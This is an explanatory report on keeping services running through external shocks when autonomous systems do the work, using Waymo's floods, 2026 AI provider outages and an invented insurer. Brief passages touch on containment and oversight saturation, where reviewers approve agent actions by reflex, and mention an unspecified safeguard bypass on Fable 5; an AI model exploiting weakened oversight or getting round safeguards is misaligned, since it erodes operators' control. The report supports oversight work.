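# Keeping services running through external shocks when autonomous systems do the work

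## What continuity means when machines run the service

Operational continuity is an organisation's ability to keep delivering a service when something outside it goes wrong. Hospitals, banks and power companies have planned for this for decades, mostly on the assumption that people do the work and machines help. In some places, software now does the work. It drives taxis through American cities, places and cancels orders on stock exchanges, and answers customers or settles claims in a growing number of offices. An organisation that runs on such systems has to keep the service going through a storm or a supplier's failure while also keeping the systems within bounds, often with the same few people doing both.

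### Five terms in three settings

An autonomous system is software or a machine that makes operational decisions and acts on them without a person approving each one. People may still watch it, set its limits or answer its queries. An external shock is a disruption that starts outside the organisation, such as a blackout, a supplier's failure, a legal order or a surge in demand. An important service is one whose loss would seriously harm its users or others. British financial regulators call this an "important business service". *Operational resilience* (2021), a joint paper by the Bank of England and two other regulators, limits the term to services that outsiders receive, which excludes payroll even if losing it would badly hurt the firm.

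Containment means keeping an autonomous system within the powers its owner gave it, and includes being able to narrow those powers or stop the system. A fallback is another way to deliver the service when the autonomous system is unavailable, using a second system, a set of fixed rules, or people.

Waymo's robotaxis are autonomous systems that provide an important service to passengers who cannot drive, and a flood is an external shock to that service. After one of its cars entered flood water in April 2026, Waymo practised containment the same day by barring its fleet from additional roads and weather conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect report that Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes the measure. The fallback is a car with a driver, which may have to come from another company.

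Financial law sets out the same parts for trading algorithms, where the important service is executing clients' trades. For containment, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, which is called kill functionality. The firm must also limit how often a strategy can repeat itself. Past that limit, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm has to plan for shocks such as the loss of an outside supplier or a data centre, and as a fallback it needs some other means of managing the orders and positions that a stopped algorithm leaves behind.

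Offices have more recently begun handing work to AI agents, programs that use large language models to carry out multi-step tasks. These agents usually run on a model hosted by another company. According to ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping outages of two to three hours in early September 2026. The outages were an external shock to any customer service desk that relied on one of these companies. The fallbacks ITPro lists are a second model, fewer functions, or a temporary return to manual work. For containment, Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, recommends giving each agent narrow, short-lived credentials and restricting where it can send data.

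### Why a shock is worse than a fault

In an ordinary fault, one sensor or server fails while demand stays normal, the inputs look familiar, and the staff who handle exceptions have room for one more. An external shock disrupts all three at once. Unfamiliar inputs push more cases outside what the system can decide, more people want the service, and the staff behind it face a longer queue or lose their own power and network. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, its cars waited at dark traffic lights for confirmation from remote staff while requests ran far above their usual volume, and some of its own facilities lost power.

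The number of cases staff handle is the total number of cases times the share the system does not decide alone, so if both double, staff get four times as many.

Many deployed agents rely heavily on people even in calm conditions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, of which 74% rely mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy, working alone, differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per thousand cases. These figures show how much human labour agents can require in normal conditions, but not how fast that need grows during a shock.

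*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that any rule for when a system should ask for help has to weigh the burden of interrupting a person against the risk of an irreversible mistake. A shock raises both, because the person has less time and the system is more likely to get the case wrong. A rule tuned on quiet days will therefore underestimate both during a shock.

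Overloaded reviewers can stop checking work properly without a visible queue forming. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the state in which agents act faster than people can check them. Reviewers come to trust the output too much, or tire of repeated approval requests and start granting them by reflex. Work then continues without a real check, and this can last a long time before an error draws attention to it.

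### Stopping when needed, carrying on when wrong

An autonomous system can fail its users by stopping when they need it or by continuing to operate incorrectly. Waymo had both kinds of trouble with water in 2026.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo told NHTSA that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. It ended up in a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, with the restrictions described above as the interim remedy, but these did not stop another empty car from driving into a flooded road in Atlanta on 20 May and getting stuck. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported that service was halted in five cities the next day. Waymo resumed service in San Antonio in September. By then, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio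 robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), it had updated its software to detect flood water better and made its weather alerts react faster.

During heavy rain in San Francisco on 18 November, one Waymo robotaxi blocked a flooded intersection beside the Panhandle park and another sat disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m. When forecasters predicted more storms for the following week, the company paused service before the rain came, according to the L.A. Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

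None of these news reports links the November stalls to the flood software, so they don't show that the cars, having learned to avoid water, became too cautious about it. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water, which leaves the cause open. A car stopped in a flood may have broken down.

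The general mechanism is better established. A self-driving car's sensors cannot show for certain whether the water ahead is passable, so its designers choose how much evidence of danger should make it stop. If they require less evidence, fewer cars drive into floods but more stop at puddles.

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants have quantified a similar choice. Their systems can miss a real danger, or they can shut the plant down when nothing is wrong, which is called a spurious trip. In *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), the safety consultancy Kenexis calculates the effect of adding a second sensor and letting either one trigger the shutdown. This reduces the probability of missing a real danger from 3.3% to 0.14%, because both sensors have to fail together, but it doubles the rate of spurious trips, because either sensor can cause one. *Spurious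 activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* treats such unwanted shutdowns as a side effect of fail-safe design in general.

Better information reduces both kinds of error. A sensor that reliably measured water depth would prevent some drownings and some needless halts, and flood detection of the kind Waymo updated is an attempt to do this. But a shock tends to make information worse, so the choice between the two errors is hardest in the conditions the organisation is preparing for.

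Stopping needlessly can also do harm. When a driverless car is unsure, its standard response is to reach a "minimal risk condition": it slows, pulls over if it can, stops and puts on its hazard lights. The aim is a safe state, in which someone can leave the system without its causing further harm. Vehicle engineers call this manoeuvre a fallback, but they use the word differently, because a parked taxi doesn't keep the service running. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of cases in which the stop itself did harm. In one, from Austin in 2026, a car halted in the roadway near a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to the scene. These reports can't show how many stops went well, but they do show that whether a stopped car is harmless depends on where it stops and who is behind it. Trading firms face a similar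 problem, and the EU regulation requires them to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading.

When an autonomous system keeps running but makes mistakes, they are harder to notice in office work than on the road, where a car might end up in a creek. Shelby describes a model that decides on credit applications while the lender gradually moves into a new group of customers. The model scores every application on time and every availability indicator stays green, but its decisions get steadily worse for people unlike those it learned from. This is silent degradation, in which outputs keep arriving on schedule while becoming less correct. A badly calibrated credit score can go unnoticed for months.

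### Recovery, continuity and resilience

Disaster recovery is the technical discipline of restoring applications, infrastructure and data after a loss. Its practitioners work to targets for how long restoration may take and how much data the organisation can tolerate losing. ITPro points out that hosted AI is hard to cover this way because a customer cannot restore a model that belongs to someone else. A restored AI system also needs checking before it goes back to work, since the same input may not give the same output twice.

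Business continuity is wider and covers who does the work, where and how while the usual arrangements are out of action. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers, requires banks to have plans to keep operating and limit their losses in a severe disruption. Insurers must take reasonable steps, including making contingency plans, to keep their activities continuous and regular.

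Operational resilience focuses on the people who use a service. The Bank of England and its fellow regulators assume that disruptions will happen. They expect each firm to identify its important services and set in advance how much disruption it will accept to each, a limit called an impact tolerance. The Central Bank of Ireland's definition, quoted in PwC's *What is operational resilience?*, covers everything from preparing for a disruption to learning from it afterwards. If an insurer's head office floods, disaster recovery restores the claims database and business continuity finds the staff another building. Operational resilience concerns whether customers, such as a family that has lost its roof, still get their money in time.

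"AI resilience" has no settled meaning yet. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* gathered views from more than 50 experts, who could not entirely agree. Backup specialists took it to mean restoring what an agent had deleted, while infrastructure teams took it to mean not depending on a single model. The article usefully distinguishes servers, which fail by going down, from agents, which can fail by finishing a task in a way nobody would have approved. Continuity planning for agents therefore has to include containment, which a plan for servers could mostly leave to the security department.

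### A trustworthy system in a fragile service

Most rules and standards for AI, including the EU's AI Act and the voluntary framework of the US standards institute NIST, concern whether a system is safe, fair, transparent and properly overseen. Shelby argues that a firm can meet all these criteria and still be exposed to disruption, because continuity is a property of the service rather than the AI system. Suppose a bank rents an accurate, well-documented and supervised model from a single supplier and has no rehearsed way of working without it. If the supplier goes offline, the bank cannot use the model, even though it is as fair and accurate as before.

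Company structure makes the gap easy to miss. Model risk specialists and AI governance committees look after the system's quality, while operations handles continuity, and in Shelby's account the two groups rarely share a register. A firm may then test a model for bias without recording which service would stop if the model stopped. Shelby reasons from the rules and invented cases and does not count such firms, so how common this is remains unknown. Shelby also accepts that the two concerns overlap, since a model whose accuracy is drifting is a problem for both departments.

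Self-driving cars stopped during the San Francisco blackout. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages were an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars.

### An invented insurer

A hypothetical home insurer receives 2,000 claims on an ordinary day. AI agents settle 90% of them and refer the other 10%, the cases they will not decide alone, to human handlers. Each of the 25 handlers clears 10 cases a day, whether an agent referred the case or the handler works it entirely by hand. So 200 referrals arrive each day, and the handlers have room for 250.

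Then a storm brings 6,000 claims a day for five days. The damage is less familiar, with wind, water and failed electrics in the same house, and the agents refer 30% of the claims. One claim in ten is an emergency, such as a home without heating or a roof open to the rain.

| | Ordinary day | Storm day |
|---|---|---|
| Claims received | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Share that the agents refer | 10% | 30% |
| Share that are emergencies | 10% | 10% |
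| Handlers | 25 | 25 |
| Cases each handler clears | 10 | 10 |

The agents are the autonomous system and the storm is the external shock. Paying claims is an important service by any definition, and the PRA requires insurers to treat a service as important if disrupting it could put policyholders' protection at risk. The agents could hold back too many claims and leave families waiting in damaged houses, or settle too freely and quickly pay thousands of wrong sums, some of which the insurer would never recover. The insurer employs 25 handlers, who answer referrals and are also the fallback if the agents go down, so a plan that counts them separately for each job would wrongly include 50 people.

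## Find what the service depends on, including shared suppliers

Like the handlers, some of the insurer's other resources have two jobs, and some of these belong to companies with which it has no contract. British regulators require banks and insurers to map the resources behind each important service, and Shelby points out that these include AI systems.

### Following one claim

An insurer can map a service's dependencies by following one claim from the customer's first contact to the payment and writing down everything that has to work at each step. For example, after a storm tears tiles off a roof, the owner logs in to the insurer's app and uploads photographs. An AI agent fetches the policy, sends the text and pictures to a language model on another company's servers, uses a tool to price the repairs, and then orders a payment or refers the claim to a handler.

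| Layer | What the claim needs | What else needs the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The hosted language model, and any model inside the pricing tool | The insurer's phone assistant |
| Data | Policy records, repair prices, weather reports | Handlers working a claim by hand |
| Cloud | Servers for the agents and the claims database | The handlers' screens |
| Power | Electricity at the data centres and offices | Handlers who work from home |
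| Communications | The customer's mobile network, the link to the model | The emergency phone line |
| Login systems | Accounts for customers and handlers, credentials for agents | The control that stops the agents |
| People | Handlers, and engineers who can change the agents' limits | The manual fallback |

The last column matters most. If the login system fails, the agents lose the claims database and the handlers who should replace them cannot sign in either. The engineers may also be unable to reach the control that stops the agents, which would make the failure a containment problem as well as a continuity problem. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components that a plan counted as backups for each other. A storm can cause one by cutting the power supply, if the handlers live in the region where it is damaging roofs.

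Each supplier has suppliers of its own, so the insurer has to repeat the exercise one level down. On 23 July 2026, network maintenance went wrong at a company that provides infrastructure to OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2026), some users of ChatGPT and of its API, through which other firms' software calls its models, saw intermittent errors over nearly seven hours. Service had begun to recover when the infrastructure company's automatic protection against traffic floods set off a second wave of disruption. Four days earlier, cloud maintenance had knocked out a database behind an internal identity service, and OpenAI (2026) reported that some users could not load or continue conversations. In another incident, a configuration update broke authentication and requests failed across ChatGPT, the API and OpenAI's coding tool Codex at the same time, so a customer that kept one of those products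 as a backup for another would have lost both.

The insurer needs to know which of its backups could fail at the same time as the systems they back up. It cannot inspect OpenAI's network contracts, but it doesn't need to for this. Suppliers' published incident reports are an easy source, because they describe dependencies that sales documents leave out.

### AI components that never reach the map

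These maps often leave out the AI. Shelby says this is because a vendor may have built a model into a product the firm bought for another purpose, or a delivery team may have added one to a workflow without telling whoever keeps the resilience register. In both cases, the AI sits at a lower level than the services the firm lists.

A purchased product can carry such a dependency. The coding tool Cursor, for example, relies on models from several suppliers. When Grok and Claude failed on 3 September 2026, Cursor also had problems and blamed them on those failures, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. A company that had listed Cursor only as a software licence, without recording the models it relies on, would have had no reason to expect this.

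The insurer's pricing tool could rely on a hidden model in the same way. To find out, the insurer can ask every vendor which models its product calls and who hosts them, then compare the answers with its own bills and network traffic. Restricting where agents may send data, which Shelby recommends for containment, also helps the insurer find dependencies, since a blocked connection reveals one that nobody had listed.

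Informal use is harder to find. Suppose the handlers have started summarising surveyors' reports with a chatbot that runs on the same model as the agents. Their 10 cases a day then depend on the model whose loss they are supposed to cover, so the fallback's real capacity is below 250 by an unmeasured amount.

### Shelby's matrix

In July 2026 Shelby proposed a matrix for sorting AI components once a firm has mapped them. One axis is criticality, or how badly a component's failure would damage an important service. The other is substitutability, or how easily the firm could keep delivering the service without the component. Substitutability has three classes. A component is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable effort and in acceptable time. It is degradable if the service could fall back on something simpler, such as fixed rules or manual work,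 and stay within its impact tolerance. It is irreducible if no workable fallback exists.

| Tier | Criticality and substitutability | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High, irreducible | Tell the board, plan for exit, get assurance from the supplier, and work to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | High, degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without it and rehearse the switch regularly |
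| 3 | Low, irreducible | Contain it, monitor it, and watch for its spread into critical services |
| 4 | Low, substitutable | Ordinary monitoring and change control |

The insurer's agents are critical because they settle 1,800 of the 2,000 claims on an ordinary day. The 25 handlers can only partly substitute for them. Working alone, the handlers can clear 250 claims a day, which is an eighth of the intake but enough to cover the 200 emergencies. If the insurer decides that it must pay emergencies on time and can let the rest wait, the agents are degradable and belong in Tier 2.

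On a storm day, 600 emergencies arrive and the same handlers reach only 250. That makes the agents irreducible, which puts them in Tier 1. Shelby warns that a firm can move from Tier 2 towards Tier 1 by cutting its human fallback team. A surge in demand has the same effect overnight with no change in staff, so it makes sense to classify each component based on the worst day the firm plans for.

The hosted model needs its own entry because the insurer could lose it but keep the rest of the agents' software. If the agents can run on another company's model, the hosted model is substitutable and belongs in Tier 2, even on a storm day. A tool that drafts routine letters would go in Tier 4.

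Shelby adds a step for suppliers that support several services. The insurer's phone assistant uses the same hosted model as the claims agents. Either service could fall back on people if it failed alone, but if the supplier fails, both need people in the same hour, and the 25 handlers cannot answer the phones and clear claims at once.

The matrix is a proposal without field results. Shelby applies it to three stylised examples from financial services, and accepts that both axes rest on judgement and would benefit from measurement. None of the four tiers covers a component of low criticality that could revert to manual work. Tier 2 also groups components that need different preparations, since a degradable component needs spare people and a substitutable one needs a second contract. The matrix is useful to the insurer mainly because someone has to write down what would replace each component,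 which also exposes fallbacks that are documented but would not work in practice.

### Three suppliers fail on one morning

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages on the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, California time. Press reports of the times conflict. For example, IBTimes Australia put full recovery at 12:38 p.m. Pacific time, about two and a half hours after the longest outage ended according to the companies' own records. The table uses the companies' records and statements.

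| Service | Start (Pacific time) | End | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:26 a.m., first notice | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:07 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m. for the routing fix, 9:55 a.m. for the status notice | A routing error |

The times for Claude come from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status entries. The fault affected seven models, including the newest, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. By 8:25 a.m. only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had problems, so a customer whose software could switch between Claude models could resume work about 50 minutes before one whose software could use only Opus.

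Reports give two sets of times for OpenAI's outage. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) cites the company's statement that a routing error began at about 7:43 a.m. and that a fix was in place at about 8:17 a.m. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) lists status entries from 7:58 a.m. to 9:55 a.m., with a mitigation at 8:50 a.m. Xinhua treats these entries as a second period of errors.

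How long customers lacked a working alternative among the three services depends on when ChatGPT is counted as usable again. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, from OpenAI's first errors to Claude's recovery. If ChatGPT was usable again from 8:17 a.m., the overlap was 34 minutes. Some users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but CircleID found no matching incident in Google's cloud status history.

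Grok's maker, SpaceXAI, apologised to its users and its "impacted compute partners" but did not name the partners or explain why the Memphis centre had failed, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic is one such partner. In May it agreed to rent all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, although it also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, so a shared cause for those two is plausible. Anthropic has not confirmed one, and WIRED reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited an outside source for its outage.

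The case for including OpenAI is weaker. Its errors began more than an hour after Claude's and Grok's, and a routing error is enough to explain them. ITPro mentions a theory that Claude and Grok users moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits, but OpenAI didn't mention a surge when it gave the cause. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their clouds that day, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro its services were working normally. Nobody has confirmed a common cause for all three outages.

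The Memphis lease is worth recording on a firm's dependency map, whatever the cause turns out to be. Claude and Grok come from competing companies with separate contracts, prices and models, but a customer that chose one as the backup for the other may still have relied on the same site for both.

### A model withdrawn overnight

An outage usually ends when engineers find the fault, but the suspension of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 had a legal cause, and ending it depended on a government.

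Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time (10:21 p.m. in London) on Friday 12 June, it received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Fortune (2026) identified the sender as the US Commerce Department, acting under export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer but keeping its other models available. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

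The government was concerned about a method Amazon researchers had found for getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models could do everything the method had got Fable 5 to do, but customers lost access whether or not that argument was right.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed the lifting. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms. Customers who reached it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer, and Anthropic said only that their access would return "as quickly as possible". Some reports put the interruption at two weeks and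 others at three; general access first returned 19 days after the order.

When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases and, as a side effect, stops more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. A claims agent would seldom trip a filter for cyber work, but the insurer's software engineers might, and any customer would have had to test the returned model before trusting it. Suppliers can also change results by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse over several weeks, an example of silent degradation.

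Having another route to the same model did not protect users. Vercel runs a gateway that lets software reach many companies' models through one connection. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reported that Vercel suspended Fable 5 for all its users and did not know "if or when" access would return. Shelby recommends putting this kind of interface between a firm's software and its models because it makes changing suppliers easier, but the firm still needs a different model to switch to.

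In June a customer could have stayed with Anthropic and moved to Opus 4.8, but on 3 September Opus 4.8 was among the models that failed alongside Fable. A second model from the same supplier therefore protects against the withdrawal of one product but gives little protection against a fault in the infrastructure the models share. The next government order may also restrict a second American supplier. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The insurer's map should therefore record which government can restrict each supplier.

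### The arithmetic of a second supplier

Suppose a supplier's model is unavailable 0.5% of the time. The insurer then loses the model for 43.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If a second supplier has the same record and the two fail independently, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.000025. Over a year, that comes to about 13 minutes.

Now suppose that a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from events that hit both, such as a failure at a data centre they share. Those events take both suppliers down for 0.0005 × 8,760 hours, or about 4.4 hours a year. The other nine-tenths of each supplier's downtime overlaps by chance for 0.0045 × 0.0045 × 8,760 hours, or about 11 minutes. The total is about 4.6 hours, about 21 times the figure for independent suppliers.

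| Arrangement | Time per year with no supplier working |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 43.8 hours |
| Two, fully independent | 13 minutes |
| Two, sharing a tenth of their downtime | 4.6 hours |
| Three, all sharing that same tenth | 4.4 hours |
| Two, sharing a twentieth of their downtime | 2.4 hours |

On these figures, a second supplier is still well worth having because it removes nine-tenths of the downtime. A third removes only another 11 minutes if the same events hit it too, while halving the downtime the suppliers share saves more than two hours. An insurer that already has two suppliers would do better to find out what they have in common than to sign up a third.

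These percentages are illustrative, and one morning of outages is not enough to estimate the real ones. But the outages on 3 September are evidence against full independence. Three independent suppliers, each down 0.5% of the time, would all be down together for about four seconds a year, and the shortest estimate of the actual overlap is 34 minutes. Suppliers can fail together without sharing a machine. If they tend to fail during busy hours, or while their engineers are making changes, their outages will coincide more often than multiplying the percentages predicts.

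The multiplication also leaves out rare, long interruptions. Nineteen days without Fable 5 is 456 hours, more than ten years of downtime at a rate of 0.5%. An insurer that looked only at a supplier's record of technical faults would have missed the largest interruption of the year.

### What the second supplier costs

None of these figures include the time it takes to switch suppliers. If the 43.8 hours of downtime are spread over 20 outages and each switch takes 20 minutes, the insurer loses nearly seven hours a year to switching, more than it loses when both suppliers are down. Ticong lists what can delay a change of supplier: missing logins and permissions, incompatible connections, lost context, and staff who have never used the replacement. Software written for one supplier's API can't switch to another's unless someone has built that capability beforehand.

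The replacement will also behave differently, and a small difference can overwhelm the handlers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two almost equally accurate systems, one of which needed about a third more human review than the other. If the insurer's second model also needed a third more review, referrals on an ordinary day would rise from 200 to about 265. The handlers can clear 250, so a queue would form even with the model and the agents working as designed.

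Using a second supplier also doubles the testing. Suppose the insurer replays 200 old claims whenever a supplier changes its model and has handlers check the results. If each handler checks 10 claims a day, every change takes 20 handler-days, and the second supplier makes its own changes. The insurer must also check with each model that the agents stay within their powers, because a limit that holds with one model may not hold with another.

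Spare capacity is the part of a backup plan that a single customer can control least. Suppose three suppliers of equal size each run at 70% of capacity. If one fails and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each of those would need to run at 105%. On 14 July 2026, a routing change at OpenAI concentrated web traffic on part of the available capacity, causing errors and timeouts for about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). During a disruption on 3 February, repeated attempts to connect added to the load and slowed recovery in one region (OpenAI, 2026). Customers who all switch at once could overload a healthy supplier in the same way. An insurer can reserve capacity in advance, but it must then pay for that capacity every day while hoping to use it only a few hours a year.

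Short outages hardly justify that expense for a home insurer. At 0.5% downtime, about 3,650 of its 730,000 claims a year would arrive while the model was down, and most could wait a few hours. A loss as long as the one in June could justify it, because 38,000 claims would arrive over 19 ordinary days and the handlers could clear only 4,750.

The insurer can limit the cost by reserving the second supplier for emergencies and sending it a few real claims every day to find faults before an emergency. On a storm day it would then need capacity for 600 claims instead of 6,000. The handlers have room for 250 referrals, and those 600 claims would produce 180 at the storm's referral rate of 30%, or about 238 if the second model needs a third more review.

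## Set how much disruption is tolerable

The insurer can't tell how much backup capacity to buy until it has decided how long a customer may wait and how many wrong payments it will accept. Those limits are its impact tolerance for the claims service. The method comes from British financial regulation, but the operator of a taxi fleet or a help desk could use it too.

### Start from the harm

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, sets the tolerance in *Building operational resilience* at the first point where a disruption would cause intolerable harm to consumers or put markets at risk. The FCA considers harm intolerable if consumers cannot easily recover from it, according to Browne Jacobson's *Three peaks of consumer protection* (2023). One example is a loss where the firm cannot put the client back in the right financial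 position.

To find how much disruption is tolerable, the PRA suggests that a firm assume the service is unavailable for some period and judge the effect. If the effect is tolerable, the firm assumes a longer outage and judges again. It ignores the outage's cause and probability, because a family waiting for a claim to repair their roof suffers the same harm whether a flood or a software update stopped the claims service. The limit has to hold at peak times too.

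Suppose one of the insurer's customers has a stained ceiling and another has no roof. The first can wait a week for a decision with little more than annoyance. Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2025) puts such inconvenience at the mild end of its scale because it is brief and costs the customer nothing. The second customer can manage a night or two under a tarpaulin. By the third day, rain is getting into the plaster and wiring, and a later payment will not make up for the nights in a cold house. The insurer therefore decides that emergency claims need an answer within 48 hours. Another insurer could justify a different limit, and one with many elderly customers would probably need a shorter one.

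### Time, volume and correctness

Every tolerance under the British rules must include a time limit. Firms must also consider adding other measures, such as a minimum share of normal capacity. The insurer adds a limit on errors.

| | Emergency claims | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A decision within 48 hours | May wait |
| Volume | All of them, up to 600 a day in a storm | No minimum during the shock |
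| Correctness | No more than 2% of payments wrong | No more than 2% of payments wrong |

This table also defines the minimum service, the part the insurer protects when it cannot do everything. In a storm, that is 600 claims out of 6,000. The other 5,400 can wait, and so can routine letters. Someone still has to review the waiting claims regularly, because a slow leak behind a wall can turn into an emergency.

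The insurer also has to say when the 48 hours begin. If they begin when the app accepts a claim, a day that a customer spends trying to reach a broken app isn't counted. Starting at the customer's first attempt to make contact is fairer, but harder to record. The PRA expects a firm to consider related services that share resources. The phone assistant is one of these, because it runs on the same model as the claims agents. If both fail, some emergencies may never reach the queue.

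### A recovery target covers one system

A recovery time objective is the longest a firm plans to take to restore a particular system. The FCA distinguishes it from an impact tolerance because firms usually still have a backlog to process after the system is restored. Firms therefore often set the objective well within the tolerance.

Suppose the insurer's claims database fails during the storm, which stops both the agents and the handlers. Once engineers have restored it, the agents need 12 hours of checks before they go back to work. A 24-hour stoppage, including the checks, leaves 600 emergencies waiting. The agents refer 180 of these to the handlers, who need most of a day to clear them. Allowing 24 hours for that queue and 12 for the checks leaves 12 of the 48 hours to repair the database, so that is its recovery target. Handlers can start work during the checks, which adds some margin.

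### A service that is running and wrong

A limit on downtime does not catch silent degradation, where the service keeps running but makes more mistakes. Suppose the agents have learned from ordinary claims to price water damage and electrical damage separately. The storm causes both in the same houses, and the agents underpay for rewiring behind wet walls. Uptime stays at 100% and every customer gets an answer within minutes. But if the error affects one payment in ten, the agents get 420 of their 4,200 daily payments wrong, or 2,100 over the five days.

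Engineers who work on distributed computer systems use the term "grey failure" when a component has only partly failed. Shelby argues that AI makes this the normal kind of failure, because the incoming cases change or a supplier alters the model. Shelby proposes that firms extend the impact tolerance to correctness by deciding in advance how bad the outputs must become before the service counts as failed.

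Shelby also claims that the resilience rules were not designed to detect such failures, which is somewhat too strong for Britain. The PRA treats a service that continues with "insufficient integrity" as outside its tolerance, and expects firms to test for this. It also accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm cannot trust the underlying data. But it gives no measure of integrity for a stream of automated decisions, and the FCA found that most firms had set their limits mainly as lengths of time. The insurer's wrong payments would count as a breach of its tolerance only if someone had defined a wrong payment and was checking for them.

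### Checking answers during the storm

The insurer calls a payment wrong if it differs by more than 10% from what the policy and the damage justify. It may not learn whether a payment was wrong until a surveyor's report or a complaint arrives weeks later, so during the storm it has to estimate the error rate by other means.

One check is to have handlers decide a random sample of the agents' claims again without seeing the agents' answers, since tired reviewers tend to approve what is in front of them. After the 180 emergency referrals, the handlers can take 70 more cases a day, and the insurer uses all 70 for checks.

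A sample of 70 payments is small enough that its error rate will often exceed 2% by chance. Two wrong payments out of 70 is already above 2%, and if the true error rate is exactly 2%, the sample will contain two or more on 41% of days. An alarm set at two would go off on all of those days, so the insurer sets it at four.

| True share of payments that are wrong | Wrong payments a day | Chance that 70 checks find four or more |
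|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84 | 5% |
| 5% | 210 | 47% |
| 10% | 420 | 93% |

The check will probably catch a collapse on the first day but could easily miss a moderate decline, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the insurer is within its limit. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of payments are wrong, handlers would have to check 149 payments and find no errors. That would take about 15 handler-days, or just over two days at 70 checks a day.

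Test cases with known answers, which Shelby calls canary sets, need almost no handler time. The insurer could take 100 past storm claims whose correct payments it has established and run them through the agents every hour. A sudden fall in the agents' score would suggest that the supplier had changed the model or that a tool had stopped working. The score will vary a little from run to run, so the insurer has to know the normal range before reacting to a change.

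Canary sets contain only damage that the insurer has seen before, so they can miss errors that the agents make on new kinds of claims. The random sample covers the new claims, but the handlers who review it also make mistakes. If two handlers working independently disagree about 5% of claims, the insurer cannot tell from their reviews whether the agents are wrong about 2%. The insurer can measure this disagreement by giving some claims to two handlers, and can find out which reviews were right by comparing them with the surveyors' reports after the storm.

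The insurer can also monitor incoming claims. A jump in the share that combine water and electrical damage is a warning, although unfamiliar claims are not necessarily wrong. Shelby accepts that all this monitoring is harder when another company hosts the model, because the customer cannot see inside it and the version may change without notice.

### How the limit changes what the insurer must build

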